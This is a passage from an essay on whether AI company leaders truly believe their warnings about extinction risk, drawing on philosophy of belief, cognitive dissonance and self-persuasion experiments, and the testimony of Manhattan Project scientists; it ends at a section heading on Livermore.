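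Much of Rey's evidence comes from how religious believers behave. He imagines a young, religious couple who are both seriously ill. If the wife had to spend two years in a luxurious convalescent hospital before her husband could join her, the husband would be glad for her. If she were about to die and he expected to follow in two years, he should be even gladder, because they both say that heaven awaits them. But Rey bets that he would grieve like anyone else. Rey also notices that believers resist questions about detail. When he asks exactly how God made light by speaking, people giggle or tell him not to take it literally. They would see the point of asking how a murder suspect reached the airport in time, even if they didn't know the answer.

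The argument from conduct is weaker for AI leaders, because they profess a probability, while Rey's couple profess something closer to certainty. Suppose a dollar saved today will be worth two dollars to a leader in old age. A 20 percent chance that she never collects it lowers its expected value to $1.60, which is still more than a dollar. She can believe her own figure and still save for retirement, so her savings are much weaker evidence against her belief than the husband's grief is against his.

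Rey also relies on the claim that God's nonexistence is obvious to anyone with common sense and some knowledge of science, so believers must at some level know that God doesn't exist. It isn't similarly obvious that AI poses no risk, since many academic researchers take the risk seriously. People who warn about AI also tend to welcome questions about detail. Detail alone proves little, since novelists supply it too, but events can contradict a forecast as specific as Amodei's about swarms of AI agents.

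Self-deception seems less likely to produce a belief in extinction than a belief in heaven, because only heaven is a comforting thought. But Rey observes that people enjoy having a part in a great drama, even an unpleasant one. Someone who thinks she is building the most important machine in history might enjoy that too.

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, explains the same kind of conduct without appealing to self-deception. He thinks many religious people have a different attitude to their doctrines than to ordinary facts. He calls this attitude to doctrine "religious credence", which is unrelated to credence in the sense of a probability. In one of his examples, researchers found that the Vezo of Madagascar treat their dead ancestors as real and powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but regard death as the end of a person in other settings.

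Van Leeuwen gives three marks of a factual belief. It guides people in every setting where it is relevant, even during a game. In one study, children pretending that modeling dough was a cookie were startled when an adult bit it, which showed that they had never lost track of what it was. People also use factual beliefs to fill in gaps when they think about other things. Anyone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will imagine it sinking, because they believe marble sinks. And people tend to give up a factual belief when they see evidence against it. Religious credence generally lacks these marks and responds more to authority. In a study of people who left cults, a conflict of values, such as finding that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt in 71 percent of cases.

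An AI leader's warning would fit the first two marks of religious credence if she never thought of it at work and it played no part in her plans for 2035. At least some people's warnings don't seem to fit the third mark, since Bengio and Amodei both say that new evidence changed their minds. Concern about AI would look more like religious credence if a company's staff lost it because an admired founder had disgraced himself.

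In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Neil Levy disputes the first mark, arguing that people's use of ordinary factual beliefs also depends on the setting. Van Leeuwen defends his distinction against Levy in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. David Lewis's mistake about Nassau Street supports Levy on this point, because Lewis used what he knew about the street only some of the time, even though nothing about it was sacred. A leader who forgets the danger while at work may therefore hold an ordinary factual belief about it but use that belief badly.

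A later commentary, *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, suggests that people often act oddly because of the content of their beliefs, not because they hold those beliefs with a special attitude. That seems plausible for human extinction. Nobody has lived through it, and a person convinced that it may happen might not know what to do about it day to day.

It is also unclear how common religious credence is, even among religious believers. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he has no systematic evidence on how many believers have this attitude and how many hold their doctrines as plain fact. Nobody has counted how many AI leaders fall into each group either.

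### Assuming something without believing it

L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman both distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. A defense lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, even though she thinks he did it. In a passage that Van Leeuwen quotes, Bratman says that a person's beliefs are the default background for her planning in every context. She can adjust that background by taking something for granted in one context only.

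A chief executive who draws up a ten-year budget assumes that the company will exist for ten years. She can do this while believing there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and she need not be compartmentalizing, because she knows what she has assumed and could say why. People who plan a wedding or take out a mortgage make a similar assumption.

An AI leader can safely assume that the world will survive when she draws up a budget, because the budget doesn't affect whether it will. The assumption is not harmless when she decides whether to release a powerful model, because that decision is partly about survival. Similarly, a pilot can assume that her flight will land safely when she plans her weekend, but she can't skip the engine checks on that basis.

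Someone can also accept a danger as a basis for planning without believing in it. A safety team might assume that its model is trying to escape, just as a bridge engineer designs for a load she never expects the bridge to carry. That is good practice, but a leader would mislead the public by saying "I think there is a 20 percent chance" if she meant only "we plan as if there were."

### What a sincere warning requires

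Some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that sincerely asserting something requires believing it. Schwitzgebel disagrees because Juliet, in his example, is sincere but only half believes what she says. He suggests that sincerity may require only judging that the statement is true, though he leaves the question open.

His suggestion fits how people ordinarily use the word. A witness who tells the court what she has concluded after careful thought is being honest, whether or not she lives by it. An honest assertion requires the speaker to judge that it is true. A leader who thinks about the evidence and concludes that the risk is 20 percent can therefore give a sincere warning even if the figure has no effect on how she runs her company. She would have a professed belief without the matching operative one. She would be lying only if she added something she knew to be false, such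 as that she weighs the risk of extinction before every launch.

The public can still hold a leader to what she said. Schwitzgebel says that he values his family over his work, but he leaves home early, comes back late and thinks about philosophy on vacation. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family matters more, he thinks the best answer is "kind of". In his view, people who declare such a belief also take on the work of living up to it. Critics can therefore fault a leader for not working to live up to her warnings, without calling her a liar.

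This dispute is partly about words. Kripke and Schwitzgebel could have a complete record of what a leader says, feels and decides, and still disagree about whether to call her state a belief. Schwitzgebel admits that how we define belief is partly a choice, but he thinks the choice is important because, if sincere talk were enough for belief, people could congratulate themselves on their good convictions without looking at how they live.

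What an AI leader does about a danger she believes in depends partly on whether it comes to mind when she sets a launch date, whether she would give the same estimate of the risk then as in an interview, and whether new evidence would change that estimate. People's beliefs are usually a weak guide to their behavior. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) reports an average correlation between the two of 0.17, from a synthesis of many earlier reviews, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in behavior. For environmental behavior, the correlation was only 0.07. A mismatch between a leader's warning and her conduct is therefore too common to show that she doesn't mean the warning.

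Granados Samayoa and Albarracín propose that a belief affects behavior only when a person draws a conclusion from it about what to do. People are more likely to do that when they are trying to decide on an action than when they are gathering information, and when the belief is closely related to the action. The belief that advanced AI is dangerous is only loosely related to the decision to launch a model, so a leader could repeat it in interviews for years without ever reaching a more closely related one, such as "releasing this model in March makes a catastrophe more likely."

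## Experiments on whether roles and rewards change beliefs

An AI executive who says her company makes the world safer may believe it because she works there, or she may have taken the job because she already believed it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning sides or payments at random. If similar people are randomly assigned to different sides and then give different answers, the assignment caused the difference. It may still have changed only what they say and not what they believe, so the better experiments pay for accurate answers or observe what people choose for themselves.

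### A dollar for saying it was fun

In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 study, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Stanford students spent half an hour repeatedly loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was away and offered them money to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. He paid some students $1 and others $20. The next participant was a young woman who secretly worked for the experimenters.

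Afterward, an interviewer who didn't know how much anyone had received asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Those who had never had to praise the tasks gave an average rating of −0.45. Students who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, which is hardly different, but those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicted that the smaller payment would change more minds. A student who found the tasks dull but called them fun has two conflicting thoughts, and a large payment gives him a good reason for the lie. Festinger and Carlsmith suggest that his discomfort depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the sum of the thoughts that conflict with what he said and *C* is the sum of those that fit it. Suppose *D* is 4 for every student, and *C* is 1 for a student paid $1 and 12 for a student paid $20. The ratio is then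 4/5, or 0.8, for the first student and 4/16, or 0.25, for the second. The student paid $1 is more uncomfortable and can't take back the lie, so he decides that the tasks were less dull than he had thought.

If that is right, a high salary may do less to change an executive's mind than critics suppose, because it gives her a reason for what she says whether or not she believes it. But shares in an AI company are worth more if its promises come true, so their owner has a reason to hope they will, whereas the student's payment didn't depend on whether the tasks were really fun.

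The theory also complicates the view that the warnings are strategic talk. An executive who freely chose to start warning about extinction because it impressed investors would be under some pressure to start believing her warnings.

The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 others. They dropped 7 of the 27 students in the $1 group and 4 of the 24 in the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. Leaving out students like them makes the $1 group look more easily persuaded.

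### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They asked students to write essays against their own opinions, either stressing that they could decline or just telling them to begin. A student who could have declined has less of an excuse, so the theory predicts that he will change his mind more. In 1983 the psychologists Croyle and Cooper found this with an essay in favor of banning alcohol on campus. The effect was 2.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). If the answers follow a bell curve, a student who wrote freely would change more than a student from a comparison group about 95 percent of the time. Each group had only ten students.

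Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with some improvements. They recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and included 3,822 in the main comparison. At most laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees. A third group wrote about other topics a university committee might look into.

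| Essay | Support for the policy afterward (1 to 9) | Average change | Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against own view, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Against own view, told to write | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Other topics, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Freedom to refuse made no difference to the students' final attitudes (−0.03 standard deviations), although those who had it felt freer. Students who freely argued for the policy, against their own view, ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favorable to it than those who wrote about other topics, and their attitudes had changed by 0.31 more. They still firmly opposed it. The students who wrote about other topics also became slightly less opposed, so something besides arguing for the policy accounts for about half of the change among those who did.

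Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted, as the theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the students who felt most conflicted ended up least in favor of raising fees. If discomfort had changed their minds, we would expect them to be most in favor, unless the change had already relieved the discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the students spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees and found some of them convincing.

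The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied that the study had not tested the effect of choice fairly. Students who were told to write the essay rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the data by how free each student had felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Among students who wrote against their own view, only those who reported high freedom shifted their attitudes toward the essay's position.

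That reanalysis loses the advantage of random assignment, because how free the students felt was not randomly assigned. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that a student who hates the idea of higher fees may feel less free while defending it and also be harder to persuade, so the two could be correlated even if neither caused the other. They also found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their "low choice" participants had felt freer than those in the 2024 study. They concede, though, that their students' sense of freedom is a reason for some skepticism about their result.

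In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the Harmon-Joneses add that Croyle and Cooper reported two experiments in 1983 and found the attitude change in only one. They ask why anyone would repeat such an unreliable study. That is a reasonable objection to the choice of experiment, but it also counts against the original finding. They also point to thousands of other dissonance experiments, involving hard decisions, effort and unwelcome information, which the replication did not test. However, Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier essay-writing studies, most with fewer than 25 people in each group. Groups that small often produce exaggerated results, and journals are more likely to publish striking results.

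The dispute over choice matters for AI companies because founders chose their work more freely than many of their engineers did. The replication does not support the idea that this freedom makes founders more prone to rationalize. It suggests that an engineer assigned to write the case for a launch may be persuaded by it about as much as an executive who volunteered to write it.

### The flood that didn't come

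Much of dissonance theory's fame also comes from a study of a group that expected flying saucers. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group along with paid observers, all pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the believers made little effort to recruit until the flood failed to come, then kept their faith and looked for converts. If people usually responded to failed predictions this way, we might expect AI leaders to warn more loudly each time a predicted danger failed to appear.

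In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared *When Prophecy Fails* with the researchers' notes, from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. In the spring, Martin reported messages from aliens telling her to spread the news. That fall, a magazine printed letters about her prophecy from Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two most important followers, and the group planned to publish a book of her teachings.

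The notes also show that the researchers influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no spaceship arrived, he went outside with Laughead, hinted that his faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead told him, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

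Some of Kelly's evidence for early recruiting dates from 18 and 19 December, after the aliens had already failed to appear once, so Festinger could have called it a response to disappointment. He could not have said that of the letters and the planned book. Kelly also reports that Martin recanted and that the group dissolved. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* describes a less definite retreat. It reports that Martin conceded that nobody can predict exact dates, but suggested that the promised rescue might have meant a spiritual uplifting. Under the name Sister Thedra, she went on to claim contact with aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment deepened, but Kelly thinks that only belief in the failed prophecy itself would count.

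Even if Gulyas is right, the case is poor evidence of how people respond when events prove them wrong. Researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, and one of them prompted the speech and the message that seemed to confirm the researchers' theory. Kelly cites studies of other religious groups in which a failed prophecy weakened members' enthusiasm or their efforts to recruit. The theory also rests on laboratory experiments, which don't depend on what happened in Martin's house.

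### Debaters who are given a side

Competitive debaters resemble executives more than students writing a five-minute essay do, because they are practiced at persuading people and want to win. Organizers assign them a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions.

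One motion expressed regret that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement. For motions like this, debaters estimated the probability of facts that would help one side, such as whether more than 35 percent of British people surveyed in 2018 thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of travel without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. The researchers paid for accuracy on both kinds of estimate. Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

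The two sides gave the same answers on average at the start of the tournament. After preparing, they differed in the direction of their assigned sides:

| What they were asked | Gap before the debate | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| Are facts that help the proposing side true? | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Will the proposing side win in other rooms? | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
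| How much should go to the charity on the proposing side? | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

The gap in confidence may not have widened during the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues measured confidence after debating only at the two online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before. The early gap in donations was small enough to be due to chance.

Before the debate, the gaps between the two sides were 0.26 standard deviations for facts, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for donations. On average, they were about a fifth as large as the gaps in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues used for comparison. With a gap of 0.26, a randomly chosen proposer would give an answer more favorable to the proposing side than a randomly chosen opponent would about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if sides had no effect.

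An hour of argument didn't reliably close the gaps, though debaters did listen. At the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The debate also reduced disagreement about facts between left and right from 4.6 points to 1.4, but not between people still defending opposite sides of the motion. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained in a survey on the tournament's second day.

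In the online tournaments, the researchers also varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize didn't reduce the gap in factual beliefs. It may have reduced the gap in confidence from about 9 points to 5, but that difference could be due to chance.

Making the prize ten times larger is a weaker test than it sounds, because the scoring rule barely penalizes small errors. A debater who gives a statement probability *r* wins the prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose she would have said 50 percent if she had no side, but says 53.5 percent, a shift of about half the average gap. If 50 percent is right, the shift lowers her chance of winning by 0.035², or about 0.12 percentage points. Her expected loss is about 6 cents when the prize is 50 euros and less than a cent when it is 5.

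Larger errors cost more. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that debaters lost about 2 euros on average with the larger prize, by comparing them with the tournament's judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. Some of that difference may be due to the judges knowing more. A prize also gives people little reason to correct a bias they don't know they have. The judges expected the debaters to be biased and overestimated the effect on factual beliefs by about a third, so awareness of the bias among debating experts hasn't eliminated it.

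### Reading the case from one side

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments on how a role affects judgment. In a 1995 experiment, 94 people read about a fictitious trial, predicted the judge's decision and bargained in pairs over a settlement. Some learned which side they would represent before they read the case, and others learned afterward.

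Both members of a pair read the same materials and were paid for accuracy, but they disagreed much more if they knew their sides while reading. Schwardmann and colleagues put the increase at 0.93 standard deviations for disagreement about the judge's decision and 1.09 for disagreement about what would be fair. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, the increases were smaller, at 0.39 and 0.65.

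Such disagreements can leave both sides paying for a trial they could have avoided. If the plaintiff expects the judge to award $60,000 and the defendant expects $30,000, each may reject a $45,000 settlement. Two AI companies negotiating a joint slowdown could fail to agree for the same reason, if each sincerely believed that its own safety record entitled it to the looser limit.

Knowing about a payment can bias people's judgment too. In an experiment by Gneezy and colleagues in 2020, 900 online workers advised a client on investments and learned of a commission for recommending one of them. Those who learned of it before reviewing the investments were 34 percentage points more likely to think the client would prefer that one than those who learned of it afterward. Only the order differed, so much of the bias seems to arise while people are examining the evidence, as Kunda's account would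 predict. Chen and Gesche found in 2017 that advisers who had earned a commission on a product were also 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, so the commission seems to have affected more than what they told clients.

This suggests giving more weight to beliefs that AI leaders began forming before they took a side. Amodei, for example, first considered the dangers of superintelligence when he had no company to defend. But founders can't study how their company affects its rivals until the company exists, so they look at most of that evidence after they have taken a side, when the people in these experiments were most biased.

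### Motive or honest updating

Even a clear difference in how two people judge the same evidence doesn't show that either is reasoning from a motive. Suppose two executives, Ana and Ben, read a report concluding that rivals copy their company's safety practices. Before reading it, Ana thought this 80 percent likely and Ben thought it 30 percent likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both know that the report's author is either always right or always wrong, and consider both possibilities equally likely.

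By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the chance that Ana should now give to the author being reliable is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The same calculation gives Ben 0.3, so Ana praises the report and Ben dismisses it. Both respond as an honest person should to a claim from an unknown source, trusting the source less if the claim is surprising, just as we would trust a thermometer less if it read 40 degrees in a snowstorm. A colleague might still accuse them both of hearing what they want to hear.

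The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that removes this difficulty. He asks a person a factual question with a numerical answer, and has her choose a number that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then receives a message saying that the true answer is higher, or that it is lower, from a source that is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. Because she thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely, she should put the chance that the source is reliable at

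(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5,

whichever message she gets. Her earlier opinion about the answer is already built into the number she chose. If she trusts the source more when its message is welcome, that opinion can't be the reason. Thaler used politically charged subjects such as crime and immigration, and found that people did put more trust in messages that suited their politics.

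One could try this method on an AI executive with a question that has a checkable answer, such as what percentage of rival companies adopted a certain safety test within a year of her own company. If she guessed 40 percent, she would then get a message that the true figure was higher or lower. Trusting "higher" more than "lower" would be evidence that she wanted her company to have influenced the others. The method can't be used directly on the chance of catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer and so can't write a message known to be true or false.

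In the debating study, the organizers assigned sides at random, so debaters on the two sides began with the same views on average. They then spent 15 minutes looking for arguments, mostly for their own side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this lopsided search explains part of the effect. A debater who has thought of five arguments for a motion and two against it should allow for the fact that she was mostly looking for arguments in favor. If she doesn't, she will be biased even if she doesn't care which side is right.

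The way an AI company could reduce its executives' bias depends on the cause. If they are biased because they spend their days preparing one side of the argument, having someone spend a week preparing the other side could help. But executives who are biased because they want the company to succeed may find fault with whatever that person brings them, so it would be better to give the decision to someone who owns no shares.

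### From debaters to chief executives

Debaters know that their side was assigned at random and that they may argue the opposite in the next round. This should make it easy to keep some distance from their assigned position, but their views still shift toward it. An executive has chosen her side and rarely gets to argue the other one, so she probably finds it harder to keep her distance. However, she may also have chosen it for good reasons.

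The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more experience than the median, compared with about 10 among the others. But the more experienced debaters were no less biased in their confidence in their assigned side. An executive has far more experience than any of them, but she usually gets it by arguing one side of the same question for years, while debaters argue both sides of many questions. It isn't clear that her kind of experience would reduce her bias.

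The experiments also don't show what happens over years. The longest follow-up in the debating study was a day. The effect of a role might grow each time an executive gives the same speech, or it might reach its full size in the first week. For debaters, it nearly reached its full size in the first 15 minutes.

An executive with billions of dollars in shares has far more at stake than a student in an experiment. That gives her much more reason to believe in her company, but she also has more to lose from some mistakes and can hire people to find them. This should keep her fairly honest about whether customers will buy the next model, because she will know within months. If she is wrong about the chance of extinction, she may never find out, or may find out too late to do anything about it. Economists have looked for self-deception among professionals with large sums at stake, for example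 by studying the homes that bankers bought for themselves, but nobody can randomly assign people to become bankers or chief executives.

Selection could strengthen the effect. In the debating study, speakers whose beliefs matched their assigned side scored higher. If investors and recruits also respond to conviction, the founders who raise the most money will tend to be those who believe most firmly in their companies.

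An AI leader also argues that the technology is extremely dangerous and that her company should keep building it. If arguing for a claim makes people believe it more, both beliefs should grow stronger. Her public risk estimate of 20 percent might then be a little higher than if she had never had to defend it.

The shifts in these experiments are small, but a small shift could be enough to change a leader's decision. In the debating study, the average gap in factual beliefs amounts to about 3.5 points on each side. The leader in the earlier example decides to continue because of a one-point difference, between 20 and 21 percent. We can't apply the 3.5 points directly to her, since the debaters were judging ordinary facts rather than the chance of the end of the world. A shift of that size would also be far too small to explain a leader who says the risk is 20 percent but runs her company as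 if it were 2 percent.

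## Weapons scientists and shuttle managers

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs, the designers of later nuclear weapons and the people who ran the space shuttle spent years on work that could kill, whereas debaters in an experiment defend their side for only an hour. Some of these scientists and managers left testimony or paperwork about what they believed.

### Why Joseph Rotblat left

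During the Second World War, the United States ran a secret program, the Manhattan Project, to build an atomic bomb. Its weapons laboratory was at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived there in 1944 with the British team. He feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it.

That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said one evening at a colleague's house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat recalls this as the betrayal of an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he foresaw a nuclear arms race. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked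 to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Someone who has made a reasoned choice should change course when the reason disappears, as Rotblat did. But the biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he could see from the beginning that his presence "was not really justified". He kept working, unhappily, because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some would put off that debate until the war was over, because the bomb might save American lives by ending the fight with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid that taking a stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat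 thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The scientists who wanted to save American lives had made a reasoned choice, whether or not it was right. Those who feared for their careers resemble the decision-maker in AI Impacts' example, who knows his project is harmful but goes ahead because he also cares about his career. Those who were curious are harder to classify, because they knew somebody might use the bomb but put off thinking about it until they had finished building it.

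Rotblat wrote this account 40 years later, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than this "moralistic account", though no less noble. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, thought Rotblat's return to Liverpool would clearly benefit British physics. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that some of Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with his story. He may have left for several reasons and later remembered the most admirable one.

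### Robert Wilson, who stayed

Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked. In the documentary *Day After Trinity* (1981, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he says he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was beaten, and that he can't understand why he didn't, given everything he believed before, during and after the war. He says that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he and his colleagues worked like automatons. He remembers working almost every night until he nearly dropped, and on weekends as well.

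This sounds like the compartment view, in which a man has beliefs that would give him reason to leave but never considers them at work, but Wilson had raised the question himself. In 1945 he put up notices for a meeting about the impact of "the gadget", as the scientists called the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, tried to dissuade him but then came to the meeting and argued that the countries about to found the United Nations should know that such a weapon was possible. The scientists feared that the military might otherwise keep it secret after the war. They agreed to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could.

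So Wilson had considered an objection to his work and accepted an answer to it, which fits both the reasoned-choice view and the motivated-estimate view. We can test how much the answer mattered to the group by looking at what they did when it stopped applying. Delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before Trinity, the first test of the bomb. Wilson does not mention anyone reconsidering in between. However, the United Nations did not formally begin until October, so the argument still had some force.

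His accounts of the meeting differ. In the film he says that 30 to 50 people came, and he describes the meeting after talking about Germany's defeat. In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982 and published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he says that about 20 people came and that the meeting took place between January and April, before the victory in Europe that the scientists expected. If he was unsure of the size and date of a meeting he organized, his recollection of what he was not thinking about deserves even less confidence. Hiroshima may also have made him feel that the question of leaving should have been more obvious than it was.

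Wilson also says he knew of nobody who left, though Rotblat, who had been in Wilson's group, left some months before the German surrender. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

Oppenheimer's younger brother Frank, also a physicist, gives better evidence for the compartment view. He recalls in the film that when Germany surrendered "nobody slowed up one little bit", because the machinery "had caught us in its trap". When the laboratory's loudspeakers announced that the bomb had devastated Hiroshima, his first reaction was "thank God it wasn't a dud." Before the sentence was over, he felt horror at all the people it had killed, and he says he doesn't think he had really thought of them until then. But he and his colleagues had often discussed demonstrating the bomb somewhere without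 people, so he had long known what it would do to a city, even though he hadn't pictured it until the announcement reminded him.

### "Technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer gave his best-known explanation in April 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. He was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against an all-out effort to develop it, and two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." By early 1951 physicists had a much better idea of how to build one, and Oppenheimer testified that the committee's tone would have been different if it had known this in 1949.

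In *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), a transcript, Oppenheimer says that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about how to use it only once it has worked. He says the same was true of the atomic bomb, which he thinks nobody opposed making. He also says that the committee's reports never mentioned the moral and political issues again after 1949.

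On the motivated-estimate view, we would expect this when scientists fall for an attractive design. But Oppenheimer also had an ordinary reason for changing his mind. He testified that with the technical knowledge he had by 1954, he would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon from the Soviets, which is a version of the argument that someone else would build it. It also helped him to say that he would not have opposed the hydrogen bomb if the physics had been better, because his opposition was one of the things that had put his clearance in danger.

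He is a stronger witness on the pace of work at Los Alamos. When asked whether it changed after Germany surrendered, he said it increased because the scientists were "still more frantic to have the job done" before the war ended. His account agrees with his brother's, but he gave it nine years after the events, while his brother gave his 36 years after.

### Seventy names in Chicago

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did protest. In an early version of a petition, the physicist Leo Szilard asked President Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. It won 59 signatures, and he rewrote it to broaden its support, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. On 17 July 1945, the day after the Trinity test, he and 69 co-signers wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) that they had feared an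 atomic attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw the petition before Hiroshima.

The signers had noticed that their original reason for the bomb was gone, and they took some risk by saying so. Gene Dannen, who published the text, found lists in the same archive folder that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date their jobs ended. He thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. But the signers asked for limits on the bomb's use, not for anyone to stop building it. Oppenheimer recalled that the debate was much livelier in Chicago than at Los Alamos. By then the Chicago laboratory had largely finished its main task, working out how to produce plutonium,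 so its staff had more time to think about what came next.

The dissenters are famous partly because they were so few. Oppenheimer estimated that Los Alamos had a thousand or more scientists, and Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only one in the whole project to leave on moral grounds. Writers and filmmakers naturally look for people who were troubled, because they have more of a story to tell. A San Diego Reader feature, for which scientists looked back after 40 years, puts one weapons physicist's recollections under the heading "One-hundred percent justified". A reader who knows only Rotblat and Wilson will overestimate how much inner conflict there was at Los Alamos.

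### What secrecy kept from whom

Groves wanted need-to-know secrecy, with each person learning only what his job required. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and only a handful were aware of its implications, according to the film distributor Docuseek. A worker who watched dials in a uranium plant without knowing what the uranium was for had no beliefs about atomic bombs to separate from his work. Families knew even less. Robert Porten, who came to Los Alamos from an army base, could write to his mother only that he was out west and the weather was gorgeous, and she didn't understand why he had written so little until the war was over.

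Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer and others insisted that science could not work if information was compartmentalized, and they won a good deal of openness, including weekly colloquia. Scientists who heard colleagues discuss the bomb's design knew what they were building, so secrecy can't explain why Wilson stayed or why Frank Oppenheimer hadn't thought of the victims.

Secrecy did hide other facts the scientists needed. J. Robert Oppenheimer sat on a panel that advised the government on using the bomb, yet he testified that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". They assumed an invasion was inevitable because someone had told them so. Secrecy also hid dissent, so a scientist with private doubts could easily think he was alone. Wilson regularly traveled to Chicago as a courier and heard talk there of a demonstration of the bomb, but he didn't learn that anyone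 had formally proposed one to the government.

### Learning to love deterrence at Livermore

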